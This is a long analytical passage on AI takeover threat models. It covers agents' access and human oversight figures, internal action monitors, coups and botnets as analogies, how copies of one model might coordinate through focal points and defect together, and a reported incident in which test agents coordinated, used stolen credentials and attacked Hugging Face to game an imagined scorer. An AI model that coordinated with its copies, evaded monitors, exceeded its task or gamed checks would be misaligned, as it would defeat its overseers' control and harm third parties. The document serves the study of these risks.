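The access given to a single deployed model is growing faster than these surveys can show. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, run continuously and act without waiting for a prompt. According to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), a dot has its own virtual computer and can connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, including Gmail, Slack and Google Drive. With the user's permission, it can also sign in to websites with stored passwords. OpenAI turns dots on by default for companies on its Enterprise plan, so they stay on unless an administrator turns them off.

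A dot that signs in as a user can access much of what that user can. A student's dot might have access to a library account, while a hospital payroll manager's might have access to the salaries and bank details of four thousand people. OpenAI's user numbers don't show how many dots have each level of access, which would matter more to a misaligned model than the total.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives more detail about what its model Claude does for outside customers. Anthropic sampled 998,481 *tool calls*, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. Customer service, sales, finance and other uses each made up no more than a few percent. Among the smaller groups, agents retrieved patients' medical records, applied fixes to live web applications and traded cryptocurrency. Anthropic couldn't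 tell whether the trades were real, and it suspects that many of the riskiest-looking actions were tests.

### What agents may do without asking

Access matters much less if a person has to approve each use of it. OpenAI's most widely available agent, the dot, can pay for purchases through a service called ChatGPT Wallet, but so far the user has to confirm every payment. The supplier in the invented example, by contrast, let its model make any payment under 5,000 euros without asking.

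Anthropic's sample allows a rougher estimate for other kinds of action. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls, which leaves 27%, or about 270,000 calls, with no sign of a person. The true number could be lower, because customers may check the results later, where Anthropic can't see. Agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, made 80% of the calls, and only 0.8% of calls looked irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

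The 0.8% also probably leaves out some actions that could do lasting harm. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. A change to a bank's software presumably counts as reversible because an engineer can undo it, but the engineer will do so only after noticing that something is wrong. A flaw that looks like an honest mistake might stay in place for years.

People watch agents less closely on harder work. They were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex. They also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Newcomers to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and after 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%, and Anthropic takes this to mean that they have moved from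 approving each step to stepping in when necessary. That's plausible for ordinary mistakes. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical information and to stop an agent that was slow or doing too much. It's less plausible that users would step in when an agent was hiding something, because the agent would try to avoid giving them such reasons to interrupt.

Formal approval can also provide little oversight. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if people approve whatever an agent proposes, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy allows. The paper suggests measuring how long reviewers take, how often they reject or edit proposals, and whether they catch wrong proposals planted by a tester. If a bank's reviewers approve 400 payments an hour and have rejected none since March, the bank has a person in the loop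 but little real review. Anthropic's 73% figure doesn't separate that bank from one whose reviewers check carefully.

Some organisations allow a model to do less than it can. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an engineering system that reads reports and recommends equipment for use deep in a well. The system is technically capable of acting on its own, but people make all the consequential decisions because a wrongly sized part is hard to correct once it is in the well. The design allows operators to give the system more freedom later, one task at a time, without building a new model.

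Anthropic found a similar gap between what Claude can handle and what its users let it do, and called it a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches for which Claude Code worked alone (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users' growing trust. Permissions do limit what a model can do, as the sceptics in an earlier section argue, but these limits may not last long because users can lift them by changing a setting.

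### Code and AI research

Models have gone furthest in writing software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, meaning code added to the shared codebase from which it builds its products. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Both figures come from the companies themselves.

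Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, warns that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of a researcher's job. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, METR's economic models imply that coding agents have at least doubled how much a researcher gets done.

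These percentages don't measure authority. If Claude writes a change and an engineer reads, understands and merges it, the engineer still decides what goes into the product. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is mildly good news because it suggests that reviewers aren't approving everything at a glance, but the bottleneck also gives the company a reason to relax reviews. If the same number of reviewers receive eight times as much code, a change that used to get an hour of review now gets seven and a half minutes, unless it waits in a queue or another model checks it.

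Anthropic also publishes figures on how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured has yet reached the next level, at which a model also chooses the problem and deploys the solution without a person.

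About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. This is the nearest real counterpart to Cotra's scenario, in which a fictional company, Magma, has hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of a model called Alex doing research. Karnofsky expected several hundred million copies, about ten thousand times the number of agents on the platform.

A monitor checks each action these agents take before allowing it. Anjaly Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions it checked in August, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see around 50, or one in 2,000. Staff who had to approve every action of 30,000 agents would have no time for other work, so supervision on this scale has to be mostly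 automatic. The monitors can catch behaviour they recognise as bad, but a low rate of blocked actions doesn't prove that the model is trustworthy.

The evidence on use and authority looks like this when set side by side.

| Where | What the model does | What limits its authority |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dots | Sign in to accounts, book, order and pay | The user confirms every payment |
| Claude, for outside customers | Calls tools, nearly half of them for software engineering | A person appears to be involved in 73% of calls |
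| Claude, writing Anthropic's code | Writes over 80% of merged code | People review the code, and this slows the work |
| Claude, doing Anthropic's research | Leads 26% of the work | People supervise, and a monitor can block any action |
| US businesses | 24.6% used some form of AI in a two-week period | The survey question doesn't cover this |

Only the second row gives a figure for how often a model acts without a person, and that figure is nearly a year old and covers one company's customers. Most of the published evidence shows that models are being used. It is consistent with models doing a great deal of work while people usually make the final decisions, though nobody has measured how carefully people make them.

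### How important the work is

Finance and information firms use AI more than most. In May 2026, 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses and 39.7% of information businesses used it, compared with 19.8% of businesses nationally, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. By October, 27.6% of health-care and social-assistance businesses used it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found rates of 50 to 60% among very large firms in finance, information and professional services.

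Firms in critical sectors also do a lot of non-critical work. A bank that drafts its marketing emails with AI counts as much in these statistics as a bank that lets AI release payments, and sales is among the functions in which firms most often use AI. The figures show that models are inside many of the organisations a misaligned model would want to reach, but not how many of those models have access to critical systems such as payments.

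The Census survey covers businesses, so it leaves out ministries and armed forces, which also buy these models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contract values don't show whether a model summarises reports or helps choose targets, and that difference matters more to the footprint claim than how many office workers use chatbots.

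A misaligned model may be most dangerous in an AI company's own research, because whoever writes the next model's training code can influence how that model behaves. Claude already does much of this work at Anthropic. If a misaligned model there could pass its goals on to its successor, it would gain more than it could from access to thousands of ordinary firms. Anthropic is also the workplace whose monitoring has been described publicly in the most detail, and its staff have more reason than most to expect a model to misbehave.

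### What agents have done without permission

Models can reach systems and data beyond their official permissions. In 2026 an AI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that the company had set up wrongly. The news agency Anadolu reported that one of the models published harmful code, which ran on 15 systems. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

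The Next Web reported in September that the UK government's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through software they relied on, without being asked to. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. We can't infer from these rates how often a model would do the same at a bank, where the safeguards would be on and most tasks would be routine. But the newer model did it more than four times as often as the older one, which is a worrying increase.

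This access was taken, in the sense used earlier, and taking it required skill at breaking into computers. The incidents therefore support the view that ability matters at least as much as they support the view that deployment matters. They also show that a model doesn't need superhuman intelligence to get past a badly configured boundary. The models are reported only to have opened files and run code, and opening a file is far from being able to change the record or approve the claim.

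Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that autonomy can lead to unintended results, and cites the company's recent cybersecurity incidents as an example. Companies put every risk they can think of into a prospectus, so the warning adds little evidence beyond the incidents themselves.

### Whether one model is everywhere

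The footprint claim depends on one model, or a few very similar ones, being used in a great many places. No company is close to a monopoly. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini and over a billion for Meta AI, though these figures can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's weekly count. The order changes when companies are ranked by revenue. Anthropic, with far fewer users, took in $17 billion in its latest quarter, and OpenAI takes in about $10 billion. Revenue may be a better guide to access than user counts if businesses tend to pay for models that do more of their work, but it is still crude.

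Suppose 40% of the firms that use AI used the same model. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, so that model would be in roughly one in ten US businesses, or one in six of those with at least 250 employees. That would be a very large reach compared with any earlier software that could act on its own. Still, most businesses wouldn't use the model, and in most of those that did, it would be helping with only a few functions.

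Even these figures combine all of a vendor's models. OpenAI sells cheaper and more expensive models at the same time, and customers switch versions at different times, so a vendor's market share is an upper limit on the share of any one model. Whether two versions would share a hidden goal depends on how their developer trained them.

Intermediaries make it harder to tell how much access a model has. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's five biggest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If some of these customers build Claude into their own products, a flaw in Claude could reach thousands of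 firms that have never dealt with Anthropic. The supplier in the invented example might buy its invoicing software from one company and its auditing software from another without knowing that both run on the same model.

### How quickly people can withdraw a model

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic switched off its best models for all customers at once. It had received an order to block foreign nationals from them, and this was the only way to comply in time. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the automation company Avantra, told ITPro that teams which had planned for the loss of any model or vendor barely noticed, while everyone else "had to scramble."

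This is the best available evidence on revocability, and it's fairly encouraging. The company was able to switch the model off, and a government order was enough to make it do so. Customers seem to have been only inconvenienced, although they may have been able to fall back on Anthropic's weaker models. Executives expect worse when asked to imagine such a loss. Earlier in the year, the automation company Zapier polled 500 executives in the United States, and 47% expected their enterprise to stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off its service the next day. Zapier benefits if firms seem to depend heavily on automation. Still, if even a quarter of those executives are right, a vendor would hesitate to switch a model off on a mere suspicion.

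People can also stop a model at other points. A user can see what a dot is doing and halt it. Amazon and Google supply much of the computing power that Anthropic needs, so they could interrupt its service as well as stop selling its models. A developer can also decide not to release a model, which is much easier than withdrawing one that a ministry already depends on. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to TVN24, too often departed from its instructions, didn't always disclose the steps it took, and sometimes used outside tools even when this was risky.

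The summer's switch-off was easy in one respect, because Anthropic knew which models to turn off and had a legal deadline. With a misaligned model, someone would have to notice the problem and then persuade the vendor that it was serious enough to justify cutting off every customer. Even then, the vendor could switch off only the copies that it or its partners run. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model. A copy that a model had placed on somebody else's machine could also keep running.

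## What coups and botnets show about position and power

The histories of coups and botnets help show whether access turns into control, which figures on access alone can't. Soldiers and officials have tried hundreds of times to seize a state they already worked for, and criminals have taken control of millions of other people's computers at once.

Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to a civil war. A coup is a closer match for the footprint claim, because the plotters start from positions that the state gave them. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat its chief executive. The definition excludes attempts by rebels, foreign armies and protesters. Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.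 They found 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

The plotters were presumably no cleverer on average than the presidents and generals they overthrew. This counts against the view that superior ability decides the outcome. If ordinary people in the right posts can beat a government about half the time, a model of roughly human ability might be able to as well.

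Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never led to open action, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression, so their 49.7% isn't the chance that any given plot would work. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters wait for the first moment when their prospects justify the risk of hanging. On his account, the success rate mostly measures how much risk plotters will accept, and a government that looked secure all year doesn't appear in the figures. Seven days is also a short time to hold power, and an AI takeover would have to last and cover more than one country.

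### Why soldiers join

A coup usually begins with a small part of the army. The rest have to decide whether to join, resist or stay in barracks. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that this makes a coup a *coordination game*, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Soldiers join the side they expect to win. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that they do so because it is hard to tell whether a coup is succeeding and extremely dangerous to choose the wrong side.

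Suppose that being on the winning side is worth 10 to a colonel and being on the losing side is worth −10. He also likes the president, so siding with the government is worth an extra 2 to him whoever wins. If he thinks the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, joining is worth 20*p* − 10 and staying loyal is worth 12 − 20*p*, so he should join if *p* is above 55%. His loyalty moves the threshold only five points from even odds, so the plotters can win him over without changing his opinion of the president, but they have to change what he expects the other colonels to do.

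The other colonels are in the same position, so their expectations can decide the outcome. With the same tanks in the same places, the coup succeeds if they all join because they expect it to win, and fails if they all stay loyal because they expect it to fail. The War on the Rocks review of the book compares this with advice to win over a hesitant politician by surrounding him with your own supporters and convincing him that everyone is about to vote your way.

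Plotters therefore try to create *common knowledge*, which in game theory means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh draws on Michael Chwe's work on this idea. If the plotters claim to be winning, a radio broadcast gives a hundred commanders a much better reason to act on the claim than private messages would, because each commander also learns that the other ninety-nine have heard it.

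The failed Soviet coup of August 1991, one of Singh's cases, shows how little high office can help without this. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they had tanks in Moscow. But television viewers saw the acting president's hands shaking at a press conference and Boris Yeltsin defying the plotters from on top of a tank. Powell and Thyne record that the plotters deposed President Gorbachev for three days. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia's attempt failed because he couldn't win enough support in the army.

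Coups from the top of a military hierarchy succeed much more often than coups from the middle or the bottom. Singh's theory can explain this, since people are more likely to believe a general than a sergeant who announces that the army has taken over. The review in Australian Outlook points out that higher rank may also bring more hard power. If so, position would matter more directly than Singh thinks. But Capozza found that the actors with the least firepower have the highest success rate, which counts against this explanation. A general's firepower also depends on expectations, because generals rely on other people to drive the tanks.

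A coup can succeed with very few plotters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the 10 soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. It also mentions 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon. French troops put M'Ba back in office within days, so that coup would fail the seven-day test. It also shows that outsiders may undo a coup that nobody inside the country resists. In Capozza's model, plotters get their weight from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and numbers alone add nothing.

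Coups are thus good evidence for one part of the footprint claim, that a few well-placed actors can seize a great deal of power without superior ability if others stand aside. They offer almost no evidence for another part, that thousands of ordinary positions add up to the same power. A model that drafted letters for every ministry in a country would have a larger footprint than Ghana's ten soldiers, but it wouldn't have their weapons or their position outside the president's office.

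### When AI replaces the people a coup needs

Kulveit and colleagues point out that rulers have always needed people who could refuse them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a leader could use advanced AI to remove this check by replacing soldiers and clerks with machines that obey only him. They describe several ways this could happen in an army that had begun replacing soldiers with robots. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that the robots follow even his illegal orders. An AI company's chief executive might have models build a secret loyalty to him into their successors, and eventually into military systems. Someone with exceptional hacking tools might seize control of the robots. The army wouldn't have to be fully automated, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups.

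They are writing about AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, so they aren't defending the middle version of the footprint claim. But parts of their argument require much less capable AI. A robot at a palace gate only has to be about as good a guard as the soldier it replaced, and it won't hesitate over which side is going to win.

Another of their scenarios closely fits Singh's theory. Most officers in a country's armed forces rely on the same AI system for advice. Plotters hack it and have it tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. The officers believe it, and nobody resists. The plotters don't need robots, because they have taken over the source each officer would use to find out what the others are doing.

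The plotters in all these scenarios are human, and only some of the argument applies to a misaligned model. The part about losing people who can refuse applies fully. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd or a clerk who won't sign a false order is as much of an obstacle to a model as to a president. If a misaligned model ran the robots and processed the orders, that obstacle would be gone, no matter who had wanted it removed.

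Part of the shared-adviser scenario also applies to a misaligned model. If the model already advised most of an army, it could mislead the army without hacking anything, so its position would replace the skill that the human plotters needed. But it would still have to give hundreds of officers the same false story at the same time. In Forethought's scenario, the plotters do this by giving every copy the same instruction, whereas copies of a misaligned model would have to coordinate among themselves. If the model falsely claimed that the chief of staff had joined the coup, an officer could also find out by telephoning the chief of staff.

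A model would have no equivalent of a president's open authority. A president can demand obedient machines and give respectable reasons, such as the need to move fast in a war, but a model that demanded them in its own name would reveal its intentions. It would also find it harder to start the rush to the winning side that Singh describes. Officers who join a general expect promotion, or at least survival, and few would expect as much from an AI that had just overthrown their government. The model would probably have to hide behind a human leader, real or invented, and an invented one couldn't appear in person.

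A real leader might solve that problem for the AI. Davidson and his co-authors note that people might unwittingly use a deceptively misaligned AI to stage a coup, which could go to plan until the AI seized power for itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* thinks this is likely, because plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily have people supervise it. The plotters would then be the ones who gave the AI its critical position, and it would need to be better than them only at judging when to stop obeying.

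Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Both measures would also make it harder for a misaligned model to take over. Using several providers works only if they are independent, and Davidson and his co-authors warn that separate contractors might all use the same company's AI to design their systems.

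### Conficker and Mirai

A botnet is almost the reverse of a coup, since its operator controls a huge number of hijacked machines, most of them in unimportant places.

Conficker was a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows. Bekker (2019) reports in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* that it reached over 10 million computers, but that its only known use was a *scareware* campaign, which used fake warnings to frighten people into paying for useless software and earned little.

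The worm's author needed somewhere to leave orders for so many machines. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how each infected computer generated 250 internet addresses a day and tried to contact them for instructions. The list looked random, but every copy of the worm generated it by the same method, so security researchers could generate it too. They registered or blocked the addresses before the author could use them. In February 2009 the author released a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April. The defenders, an informal group from software companies, universities and the bodies that run the internet's address system, had less than three weeks to arrange the blocking with over 100 countries.

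They believe that this kept the author from controlling the botnet. Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed agreed, but all 15 interviewees were members of the working group itself. Blocking can't fully explain why no serious attack came, because nearly a million computers updated themselves to the new version anyway, and that would have been plenty for one. The author's intentions remain unclear. Perhaps he or she wanted money rather than damage, and found that a botnet watched by much of the security industry had become too risky to use.

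Mirai did far more damage with fewer machines. It appeared in 2016 and took over several hundred thousand internet-connected devices such as security cameras and home routers, mostly by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. That October, attackers used it to flood the company Dyn with traffic. Dyn ran part of the system that lets a browser find a website from its name, so Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became hard to reach for much of the day in parts of the United States and Europe.

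Security cameras are far from any critical position, but these mattered because they could all reach one company on which many others depended. The number of instances drafting marketing copy may likewise matter to a misaligned model if they can send messages to a power grid's control room or to the people who work there. This qualifies the earlier point that ten thousand such instances may be less useful than one in the control room.

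But Mirai's operators could use their cameras only to send traffic. They couldn't change Dyn's records or give its staff orders, and the websites came back when engineers dealt with the flood. Conficker's author could have run almost any program on the infected machines, but other people kept blocking the command channel, and the author did little with the machines that remained. Neither botnet's operators came close to governing anything. Someone who hijacks an organisation's computers controls those machines, but the staff still take orders from their managers.

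Besides sending traffic, an AI model at a company like Dyn can answer customers, rewrite software and draft managers' emails, so it might influence the organisation as well as its computers. Conficker's machines had to wait for orders, but if several instances of a model had the same hidden goal, each could keep working towards it with the command channel blocked. They would still have to choose the same target and the same hour to produce a flood like Mirai's.

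### Soldiers, hijacked computers and copies of a model

A colonel plotting a coup has to ask other colonels whether they would join, and he risks asking one who will report him. Copies of one model share their weights, so a copy can learn something about the others by considering what it would do in their place. It might even pick a meeting place as Conficker's machines did, by working out where every other copy would go. Experiments are needed to show whether copies of today's models can do this reliably. Shared weights also help the defenders, because a developer can put a copy of the model through a staged coup as often as it likes and watch how it behaves, provided that the model doesn't notice that the coup is staged. A government can't duplicate its defence minister to run the same test.

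AI instances could also act faster than human coup plotters. Plotters need hours to move troops, which gives loyal officers time to contact one another. Instances with access to payments, email and power stations could all act within a minute of an agreed time, before people could contact one another. This advantage shrinks if their plan depends on people joining in, because officers would take as long to decide whether to join an AI's coup as they would a general's.

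Governments keep officers loyal partly with salaries and pensions, and with the threat of what will happen to them and their families if they rebel. A model has no career or family. It may still have something to lose, because a failed attempt could lead its developer to retrain or delete it. Capozza's idea that plotters act when the odds justify the risk gives a rough way to see what difference this makes. If success is worth *V* and failure costs *L*, acting is worthwhile when

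*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently when *p* > *L* ÷ (*V* + *L*).

For an officer who would lose as much by failing as he would gain by winning, the threshold is 50%. A model that expects its developer to replace it next month anyway might lose only a ninth as much by failing as it would gain by winning, which lowers the threshold to 10%. Such models would make more attempts than officers do and fail at most of them, which would at least warn people. A model like Cotra's Alex, whose odds improve as it waits, would have more to lose and would behave more like a cautious general.

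A widely deployed AI would have even more to lose, because one copy's failure could get all the others shut down. A government that uncovers a plot has to work out which officers were involved, because it can't dismiss the whole army overnight. A vendor can withdraw every copy it runs without knowing which ones would have joined. Anthropic withdrew its best models in the summer of 2026, though for a different reason.

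Conficker had no such switch. The people who blocked its addresses couldn't clean the infected machines, which belonged to millions of different owners. The group's chairman, Rodney Joffe, said "The operation was a complete success, but the patient died", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*. Bekker put the number of computers still open to the worm's control in 2019 at up to 500,000. A developer that had published a misaligned model's weights would face much the same problem. It could announce the danger and offer a safer version, but other people would have to install it. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in Windows about a month before Conficker appeared, and in January 2009 the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still didn't have it.

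## Whether copies of one model can act together

Conficker's machines took orders from the worm's author, but nobody would be sending orders to the copies of a misaligned model. To carry out one plan, the copies would need four things:

- *A shared goal.* The instances want the same outcome, or different outcomes that one plan would bring about.
- *Recognition.* Each instance has good reason to believe that the others exist and would join in.
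- *A channel, or a way to do without one.* The instances can exchange messages, or each can work out what the others will do.
- *Timing.* They act at the same time, or in an order that works.

Shared training makes copies of a model more likely to pursue the same outcome, but less so than it seems. If every copy wants a high score on its own task, a copy at a bank and a copy at a ministry want different scores, and neither gains when the other succeeds. Philosophers call such a goal *indexical* because what it refers to depends on who has it, as with the word "I". Copies that all wanted the same state of the world, such as their developer losing control of its servers, would have much more reason to help one another.

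To recognize the ministry's instance as an ally, the bank's instance would have to believe that the other shares its hidden goal, can do something useful about it, and expects the same of the bank's instance. Reading in the news that the ministry uses the same model would not be enough. Officers deciding whether to join a coup face this problem too.

People can sometimes coordinate without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. An answer that stands out like this is called a *focal point*. Copies of one model might be better than people at finding focal points, since they would tend to think of the same things, but they would have to be very good at it. If 10,000 copies tried to guess the right day to act and 99% picked the same one, 100 would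 act on other days. If half of those were early, people would see 50 attempts before the main one.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways that groups of AI systems can go wrong into *miscoordination*, *conflict* and *collusion*. Systems miscoordinate when they have the same aims but fail to work together, and are in conflict when they have different aims and fail to cooperate. A takeover by copies would be a case of collusion. Miscoordination and conflict are usually harmful too, but among the copies they would make a takeover less likely to work.

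### Hubinger's argument that similar AIs defect together

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that AIs built in similar ways would coordinate easily. Because training costs so much more than running copies, he expected most organisations to rent or buy the first very capable AI instead of training their own. A government that didn't want to depend on a foreign company might train a rival, but it would probably copy the method that had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Hubinger also expected AIs to help build their successors, and the successors to be about as aligned as the AIs that built them. By the time smaller and more reckless developers could match the first system, he argued, the leaders would be far ahead of it.

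If Hubinger is right, the world's AIs will be about equally aligned or about equally misaligned. This would rule out a future in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check. He also thought that people would probably get no *warning shot*, a failure that reveals the danger while they can still act on it. If the first very capable system is deceptive and its developer misses this during training, all the copies can wait, showing no sign of trouble to the organizations using them, and then defect together when people can no longer recover.

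One reader doubted that AIs with similar designs would have similar goals. Organisations often *fine-tune* a model (train it further for their own work), and the reader expected alignment to depend heavily on how they did this. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly changes which task it does, not its goals. The reader also pointed out that people are built alike and still fail to coordinate, and that even identical systems can conflict if their goals are indexical, meaning defined relative to the system that holds them. Hubinger accepted that some goals would be indexical, but he expected AIs to be much more alike than people are.

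The reader's main objection was that similarity between AIs doesn't explain why there would be no warning before a revolt. To go from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated revolt, a group of AIs would need a sudden jump in ability, which similarity doesn't cause. If its abilities grow gradually, the group should at some point be bad at deception and get caught. Warnings could also come from other sources. The group might expect its developer to replace it, and so try a plan that it knows will probably fail. People might demonstrate the deception themselves, or another AI might expose it. The reader thought that similarity made exposure by another AI less likely but had little effect on the other sources of warning.

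Hubinger answered that a misaligned AI has less reason to gamble before it is replaced if its successor will want much the same things. Another participant argued that there might be no warning even without a jump. Sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain may never see a failed mutiny, even if the crew's strength grows steadily. AIs might likewise learn to deceive people and to judge their own chances before they can win. The critic accepted that there might be no failed attempt to take over the world, but still expected smaller deceptions first, such as an AI tricking a chief executive into giving it the company's money.

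Hubinger also counted something as a warning only if a deployed model had caused real harm, while the critic would accept a laboratory result if it could persuade experts. Both were guessing in 2020, because nobody had yet seen many AI instances coordinate without permission.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can break into a program through one specified flaw. An agent shows it has succeeded by submitting a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test's makers hadn't realised that some of the flaws, in an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, couldn't be used to break in, so many agents had an impossible task.

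*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how agents began communicating through an internal software store. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same store and left a message there asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face.

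The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But most of them had concluded from the paper that describes ExploitGym that an automated scorer would also read the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they imagined. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

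The investigators used an AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest period. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

The group soon had something like managers. An agent with a large budget took over much of the work of the agent that had started the board, and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that could be traced back to it. Agents also developed rules for using shared tools. For example, they used a "hold" to tell others to leave something alone, and a "veto" was supposed to stop a proposed action.

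Some experiments could ruin an agent's chance of passing. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, or that had already seen the flag and so expected the scorer to fail them anyway. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but agreed after others pressed it, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is some evidence against the idea that indexical goals would prevent copies from cooperating, since these agents risked their own scores to benefit others. But most of them believed they had little left to lose. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments set it up, then removed it minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its own result too high.

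Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." The investigators describe one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another stopped short of an action that could have shut down some of Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, and another agent vetoed the idea because it amounted to manipulating a person. The agent that vetoed it had earlier found the credentials that helped start the attack.

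No agent told a person what was happening. The investigators searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it, so their silence may not be strong evidence of loyalty to the group. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

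### What the investigators could see

The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They believe this covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of computing credits but didn't pay them.

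OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also disclose that they knew they might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting. They stand by their findings.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that the investigators couldn't run, so they couldn't repeat the episode under different conditions, such as a test with no impossible tasks. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. Anyone assessing whether these models might attempt a takeover would need answers to those questions.

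Most of the remaining agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that the investigators also used to analyse the transcripts. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators thought it may have made the agents look more honest and more impressive than they were. They noticed no lies, but they couldn't rule out that it had deceived them. Drexler's argument is a reason to use a different model for such work.

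### What the agents had in common

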